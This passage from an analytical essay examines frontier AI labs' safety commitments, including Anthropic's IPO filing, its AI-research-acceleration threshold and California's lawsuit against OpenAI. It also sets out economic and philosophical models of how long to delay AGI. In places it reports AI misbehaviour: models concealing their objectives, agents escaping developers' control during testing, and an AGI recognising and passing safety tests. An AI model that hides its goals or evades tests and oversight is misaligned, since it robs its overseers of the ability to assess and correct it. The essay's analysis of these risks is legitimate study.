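That does not show that profit was the motive. Someone who accepts Anthropic's case for competing at the frontier would want the company to keep up even if it earned nothing, because it would otherwise lose its influence. The critical essay points to money as the explanation. Investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the promise and at vastly more when it withdrew it. The timing fits both explanations equally well, because Anthropic's rivals and its own models had also become much stronger by then.

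### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and listed its shares the next month. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on the cover that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors are therefore allowed to put safety ahead of profit, but the duty to balance these interests does not specify how much profit to give up.

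Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This arrangement protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders but makes the company's caution depend on its founders.

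Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure their alignment. Anthropic also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the cost of a catastrophe. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as admitting that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them.

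The State of AI argues that the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing carry more weight than a chief executive's essays, because the company is legally liable for them. That is true, but lawyers also tend to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote far less about the risks to everyone else than about the risks to investors. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this is better seen as a reason to require a second document about the risks to everyone else than as a sign of bad faith.

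Mowshowitz was disappointed by Anthropic's filing, in which he thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for precautions. By his account, Anthropic repeated that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also reads its central business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails. Amodei has asked for laws to limit full recursive self-improvement. That is consistent with the plan as long as the limits also bind Anthropic's competitors, but in the meantime Anthropic has told its shareholders that it is pursuing what he wants to limit.

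Anthropic has $131 billion in hand by Mowshowitz's count, which would pay for a long delay. But he also counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, or about 12 years of sales at the company's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Its plans therefore depend on very fast growth, and it would struggle to pay for the computers it has ordered if it stopped releasing stronger models.

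The filing also contains evidence that Anthropic has given up business. It had refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could drive away other customers, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the filing also warns more broadly about the consequences of the company's views on safety. This shows that Anthropic will lose business over some principles, though the dispute concerned what customers may do with a model, not how thoroughly Anthropic tests it.

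### The number in the August risk report

Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

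Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its Risk Report, which METR read. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

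The difference of 0.03 matters because the threshold was 2. The public wording put Anthropic on the safe side of that threshold, which it privately thought it might have crossed. The wording may have been innocent, since Anthropic also wrote privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The company was also about to sell shares, which may have influenced the wording, but nothing published connects the two. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

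METR had already criticised this part of Anthropic's reasoning in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February risk report. It objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion very well either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. This secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, and may also improve safety if it keeps the rest of the field from speeding up. The public cannot tell which purpose mattered more to Anthropic.

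### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the most specific allegation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of incident, OpenAI did not disclose about two thirds of them. The figures may not be comparable, because a company can leave minor or duplicate incidents off a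 public list without meaning to deceive anyone.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major laboratory had found the same problem and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that the company had published since the attack. Those reports are a better answer to the charge that OpenAI hid the attack than to the charge that it ignored the warning signs.

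The court has not ruled on these allegations. Even if Bonta proves all of them, he will not necessarily have shown that commercial pressure was the cause, because a research institute could also run a dangerous test without watching it closely. The case is relevant to commerce mainly because he wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The standard penalty of $2,500 per violation would total only $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents against each of the two defendants, although it might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum.

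### Delays, staff and publications

Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed valuable work, which is the strongest evidence against a simple decline in safety work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. The delay came nine months after Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and within weeks of its going public. OpenAI also paused some of its work on Astra, and both companies first released their strongest cyber models only to selected users.

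These decisions slowed the companies down, but the companies also had commercial reasons to be careful. A model that broke into customers' systems would be bad for business, and by late 2026 the companies were facing lawsuits and possible new laws. Restricted access was also not always as strict as it sounded. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

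Figures for safety staff are scarce, and they show growth at one company and departures at another. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far that year, so it had nearly doubled. In the same month, a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there had left. His count covered only people working on long-term risks, and OpenAI could reply that other people had joined teams working on misuse and security.

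In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI, but it did not say how much would go to safety. The extra monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the attack on Hugging Face is a recurring expense, but neither this nor the Foundation's promise shows what share of the company's budget goes to safety, or whether that share has risen.

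Publication of safety information has improved most. OpenAI and Anthropic usually release a system card with each major model, describing its tests and known faults. Technology companies seldom publish such detail about faults in other kinds of product. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of Anthropic's regular risk reports at first but changed his mind after reading August's 186-page report. He found alarming information in it that the company did not have to reveal, and thought the mistakes were no worse than he would have expected.

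Safety reporting has sometimes lapsed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before it published a model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without one, saying it was not a frontier model. A card can accurately describe hurried testing, so longer cards do not show that companies test more thoroughly.

### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the broadest comparison available. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they did not consider the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

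The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some made their promises conditional on competitors' actions. It is hard to blame any one company's leaders for the weaker pledges, since all four companies made such changes. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release systems even if this was "demonstrably unsafe". His claim goes further than the written policies, since OpenAI's clause allows an adjustment only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

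Overall scores in the AI Safety Index do not show a decline. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. In the July 2025 edition, they scored 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. Fortune (2025) reported that every company in the December edition got a D or an F for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. By July 2026, the best grade for those plans had risen to a C-. However, a company can raise its overall score through better testing and fuller publications while withdrawing the promise that would cost it most. Because models are becoming more dangerous, a company whose safety work stays at the same standard may also be falling behind.

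The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which may influence what it chooses to measure, although independent reviewers give the grades. It also asks useful questions about who can stop a release. The reviewers want OpenAI to stop letting its leaders overrule its safety advisers. They could not work out which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

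### Money, prestige and national advantage

Competition has affected safety commitments, as companies have written it into their policies. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from wanting profit. OpenAI may have presented GPT-4o the day before Google's conference to attract customers or to get headlines. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, but it is hard for others to tell whether an executive is motivated by greed or ambition.

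Company leaders cite both commercial and geopolitical pressures. In September, Amodei blamed "commercial incentives" for making the risks worse, and in the next paragraph worried that holding back could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. According to The State of AI, Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and has since left, described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Competition would create that difficulty even if the companies were not competing for money.

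A comparison with developers that sell nothing would help, but there are hardly any at the frontier. Safe Superintelligence has published too little to judge. DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund founded and funded, needed customers less than most of its rivals did in its early years, yet it still got an F in the index. This suggests that less commercial pressure is not enough to make a developer careful, though DeepSeek also differs from the American companies in its size, its government and its policy of publishing weights.

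The companies already hold data that could better separate these motives. For each model, they know when training finished, how much time testers requested, how much they got and who shortened it. Suppose testers usually got 30 days but only 12 when a rival was about to launch a product. If testing time shrank just as much before a scientific announcement that earned nothing, prestige would be a likely cause. If it shrank after a strong Chinese release but not after an American one, national rivalry would be more plausible. Short tests just before fundraising or quarterly results would suggest a financial motive. Because there are so few major releases, researchers would need records from several companies to rule out chance.

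Records of how companies allocated computing power would help too. If companies refused safety teams' requests more often when customer demand was high, that would support the account Fortune's sources gave of OpenAI in 2023. Bonta's lawyers may obtain some of OpenAI's internal documents through the lawsuit. Embedded evaluators could record testing times and refused requests as they happen, provided the companies let them publish what they find.

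## What waiting costs and what it gains

How long a company should wait before releasing an AGI depends on how much safer the delay would make it and on what people would lose in the meantime. A few philosophers and economists have built models that quantify both.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by how it affects people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares fully deploying superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people can stay safe by refusing to play, whereas they still die if they go without superintelligence.

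Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for the rest of their lives. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years on average, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence raised the average only to 60 years left, *x* would have to be below about 33%.

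These limits depend on everyone getting the treatment. If only one person in a hundred got it, average life expectancy would rise to about 54 years, and the limit would be about 25%. The limits also come from comparing a launch today with no launch ever. Most people who want to delay AGI would launch it once it was safer, so the 97% figure is not an argument against them.

### When the risk falls with time

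Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch, and *k* the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. With the figures above, *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If the risk today is *p*₀, a person who waits *t* years for the launch can expect to live for

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*))/*m*₁ years.

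The part before the plus sign is the time they live before the launch. The rest is the 1,400 years, multiplied by their chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it goes well. The total is highest when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year. The formula then puts the best time to launch at about 9.5 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At the start, a year's delay lowers the risk by about five percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year lowers it by only about two points, and the deaths during that year cancel the gain.

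The best waiting time is fairly stable when safety improves at this speed. In Bostrom's table, where the risk also falls continuously but ends each year exactly 10% lower, the wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and if people are averse to gambling with their lives as well, it is 8.4 years. The wait is more sensitive to how much a successful launch would extend life. If it raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the best time to launch in the illustration would be after 20 years, when the risk had fallen to about 7%.

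When progress is slow, small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately, but with the 3% discount it is to wait 29 years. Waits are also short when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, so the long waits come from rates in between.

The 2.5% death rate is too high for the near future. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the people alive. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, while the model spreads them evenly over time. If the rate stayed at 0.8% throughout the wait, the best risk at which to launch would be about 7%, and the wait would be about 20 years. The rate would rise as the people alive today grew older, so a more realistic wait is between 9.5 and 20 years.

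An average also hides conflicts between people's interests. In the same illustration, someone with 8 years left to live should want to launch immediately at a 50% risk, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore mean launching earlier.

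### Counting the survival of humanity

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. He argued that each year of delay in spreading through the universe prevents an enormous number of possible lives, but that safety still matters far more than speed. If humanity's future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years. The 2003 paper already acknowledged that people who care only about those now alive have more reason to hurry, so the two papers differ mainly in whose lives they count.

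The same formula can show how much this matters. Suppose that only humanity's survival counts, that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping people out each year, and that a successful launch ends those dangers. Then *m*₀ is 0.001 and *m*₁ is zero. If the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year, the best launch risk is about 1% and the wait is about 39 years. Here are the results for other rates of progress, all continuous:

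| How fast the risk falls | Counting existing lives | Counting only humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Launch now, at 50% risk | Wait 170 years, until the risk is 9% |
| 10% a year | Wait 9.5 years, until the risk is 19% | Wait 39 years, until the risk is 1% |
| 50% a year | Wait 4.8 years, until the risk is 5% | Wait 11 years, until the risk is 0.2% |

With progress of 10% a year, launching after 9.5 years gives humanity about an 80% chance of surviving, and launching after 39 years gives it about 95%. But at the model's death rate, about 62% of the people alive today would die during the longer wait, compared with 21% during the shorter one.

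The longer waits depend on other dangers being small. If those dangers had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, the survival-only wait at 10% progress would fall from 39 years to 17, and the launch risk would rise to 9%. So people who care only about the distant future should still want AGI fairly soon if they think nuclear war or engineered diseases are likely to end humanity without it.

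Few people care only about themselves or only about the distant future, and someone who cares about both would probably choose a longer wait than Bostrom's. One reader reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

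### The pause after AGI exists

Safety research probably does not advance at a steady rate. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases, one before anyone can build an AGI and one in which developers have an AGI but hold it back. In the second phase, researchers can work on the AGI itself and use its abilities to speed up their research. He expects these advantages to bring rapid gains that soon run out.

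In one of his scenarios, an AGI already exists, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The risk therefore nearly halves in the first 16 months but takes decades to halve again. If the starting risk is 5%, the best pause is 3.6 months. At 20% or 50% it is 16 months, and at 80% or more it is a little over six years.

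These pauses end exactly when one of the assumed periods ends, because waiting becomes much less worthwhile when progress suddenly slows. The scenario therefore gives a good reason to pause while research on the finished AGI is going quickly, but little reason to think the fast period will last 16 months. If it lasted five years, the best pause could be far longer. A short pause can also leave a large risk, since someone who starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone and waits 16 months still has a 26% chance of doing so at launch.

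In Bostrom's model, reaching AGI sooner can also be better. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research before AGI lowers it by 5% a year. If developers could skip those ten years, they should do so under the model, then pause for 16 months and launch at a 26% risk. If they took the ten years and then paused for the same 16 months, they would launch at about 16%. For existing people, getting the cures ten years earlier outweighs the extra ten points of risk. If only humanity's survival counts, skipping the ten years would be far worse than taking them.

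The pause also has to be safe. In the basic version of the model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Another version of Bostrom's model partly accounts for such dangers by doubling the death rate once AGI exists. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is still 16 months, but with a starting risk of 80%, it falls from about six years to two and a half.

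Another version adds safety tests. The developer does not know how dangerous the AGI is, and the AGI fails each test with a probability equal to the true risk. In the scenario where AGI already exists, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster progress in later years, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom points out that tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. They also help only if the AGI does not recognise them, since the developer would launch early if a dangerous AGI passed every test.

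A company that paused alone could wait only until a competitor caught up. Bostrom sees this as an advantage, because such a pause cannot become permanent and needs no new regulator. But he thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead. That lead might be enough for the first 3.6 months of rapid progress, but a 16-month pause would probably need an agreement.

### Growth against extinction

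*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by the economist Charles Jones, uses a simple model to examine how much risk people should take in exchange for becoming richer. In the model, AI raises incomes by 10% a year for as long as people use it, but each year of use also has some chance of ending humanity. The model implies that people should stop when the growth rate divided by the yearly risk equals the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the United States, where people value a year of life at around $250,000 and spend about $40,000 a year.

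If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5 and people should stop immediately. If the risk is 1%, the ratio is 10, so they should continue until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of spending. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call log utility, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one in three risk of extinction. If well-being levels off somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

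In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, compared with ordinary growth of 2% a year and a life expectancy of 100 years:

| How quickly extra income loses its value | 10% growth | Unlimited income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
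| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited income hardly changes the lower two rows, because well-being has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer lives make a big difference because that ceiling does not limit them. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mainly on AGI improving medicine enough to lengthen lives, rather than on it making people richer.

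*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an example in which AI raises growth to 30% a year, yet people with a risk aversion of 1.5 should accept an extinction risk of no more than 0.0028%, or about one in 36,000. That is less than a thousandth of Jones's 4.9%. The models differ in several ways, but the gap is too large for either figure to be used as a safety standard.

Jones also finds that caring more about the future can increase the risk worth taking. When people barely discount the future and AI halves the death rate, the highest risk worth taking rises to about 91%, because every later generation also lives longer. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, but Jones's model compares using AI with never using it. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work lowers the risk, and people who cared about the distant future would have the most reason to wait.

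In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, he reported that his code had failed to find the best pause overall because of an error, and that pausing was the better choice in some cases once he corrected it. Such mistakes are easy to make and hard for readers to spot. The reader who reran Bostrom's model also found one. With a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years, not the 14 in the table.

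### Learning by waiting and learning by use

So far, safety has improved simply as time passed, but people may also need to learn how dangerous AI is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology whose risks become clearer over time. If some of the damage would be irreversible, society should adopt the technology slowly, because it can still adopt it later but may not be able to undo the harm from adopting it too early.

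In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, another economist, assumes instead that regulators discover harms by watching people use AI. If so, waiting teaches them little, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. This argument is stronger when people can stop using the AI if it proves harmful.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI would bring benefits worth 10 in its first year but has a 20% chance of doing irreversible damage worth 100. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value of 10 − 20, or −10. If a year of laboratory work would show whether it is harmful, the developer should wait. If only use can show this, the developer could release it to 1% of people to find out. The expected loss from that trial is 0.1 if benefits and damage are both proportional to the number of users.

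But if the AI could do all its damage from a single computer, the trial would have an expected loss of 19.9, which is worse than releasing it to everyone, because the danger is the same and the benefits are smaller. Gans's argument works well for harms that grow with use and that a company can stop by withdrawing the product, such as fraud or bad medical advice. For an AGI that might escape, Acemoglu and Lensman's advice is better, if researchers can learn something while they wait.

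### Rivals, cures and the rate of progress

Bostrom's formulas treat the launch date as one person's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rival states. In the model, an AGI deployed without any safety research is almost certain to be misaligned, and more research time makes it safer. But each state has to compare what it would get by deploying first with what it would get by following.

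A small chance that a careless rival launches first can undo the case for waiting. In the illustration where the risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year, the best wait is 9.5 years. If there is also a 5% chance each year that a rival launches a system twice as dangerous, the best wait falls to about 4.3 years and the risk at launch rises to 32%. If the chance is 10%, the best choice is to launch immediately, because each year of waiting cuts the risk from the careful developer's system by a tenth, but the chance of a rival launch adds the same amount back. An agreement that stopped the rival would make the 9.5-year wait worthwhile again, so people who accept these figures have a strong reason to seek one.

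The models also assume that only full AGI can greatly extend life, but narrower tools such as AlphaFold might provide some of the same benefits. If these tools doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait in the illustration would rise from 9.5 years to about 16, and the launch risk would fall to 10%. Bostrom said that progress against ageing would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. But he doubts that AI short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials.

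AGI's own cures might need trials too, but this hardly affects the best launch date. If the cures arrived ten years after launch, it would still be best to launch at a risk of about 19%, because each year of delay would still push them back by a year.

Nobody knows how fast the risk is falling, or whether it is falling at all. The rate depends partly on what people do during a delay, so any proposal for a long delay needs a plan for using the time. Rejecting a long delay also requires a guess about how much such a plan would achieve.

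### Objections to counting only existing people

Several replies to Bostrom object to his measure of what is good for people. Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, many existing people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He also said that he was working out what the person-affecting view implies as one part of a broader ethical outlook, and that he does not endorse that view all things considered.

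That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the wish for humanity to continue has no equivalent on the other side. Someone who strongly wants humanity to continue should prefer a wait closer to the survival-only figures, even if they don't value future people for those people's own sake. This preference could therefore change the answer even within the person-affecting view.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of effectively arguing for rushing while being able to say that he was only doing calculations. Bostrom's paper does state that its analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He had called for democratic consent before, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, since nobody could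 opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it.

Another reader asked what the same reasoning would have implied for earlier generations. In the simplest model, a 1,400-year life is worth 35 ordinary ones, so people in any century should have accepted a 96% chance of extinction in exchange for a 4% chance of such lives. If they had, almost certainly nobody would be alive today. Bostrom's later models give less weight to each extra year of a long life. Under those models, earlier generations should have been more cautious, but they could still have taken large risks with everyone who came after them.

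The simplest model also does not distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 97% of people. A reader argued that most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, and that the gamble is worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that there may be reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to advance. Jones's model also treats the two kinds of risk as equal. He notes that many people feel they are not, and that accounting for this could lower the risk worth accepting.
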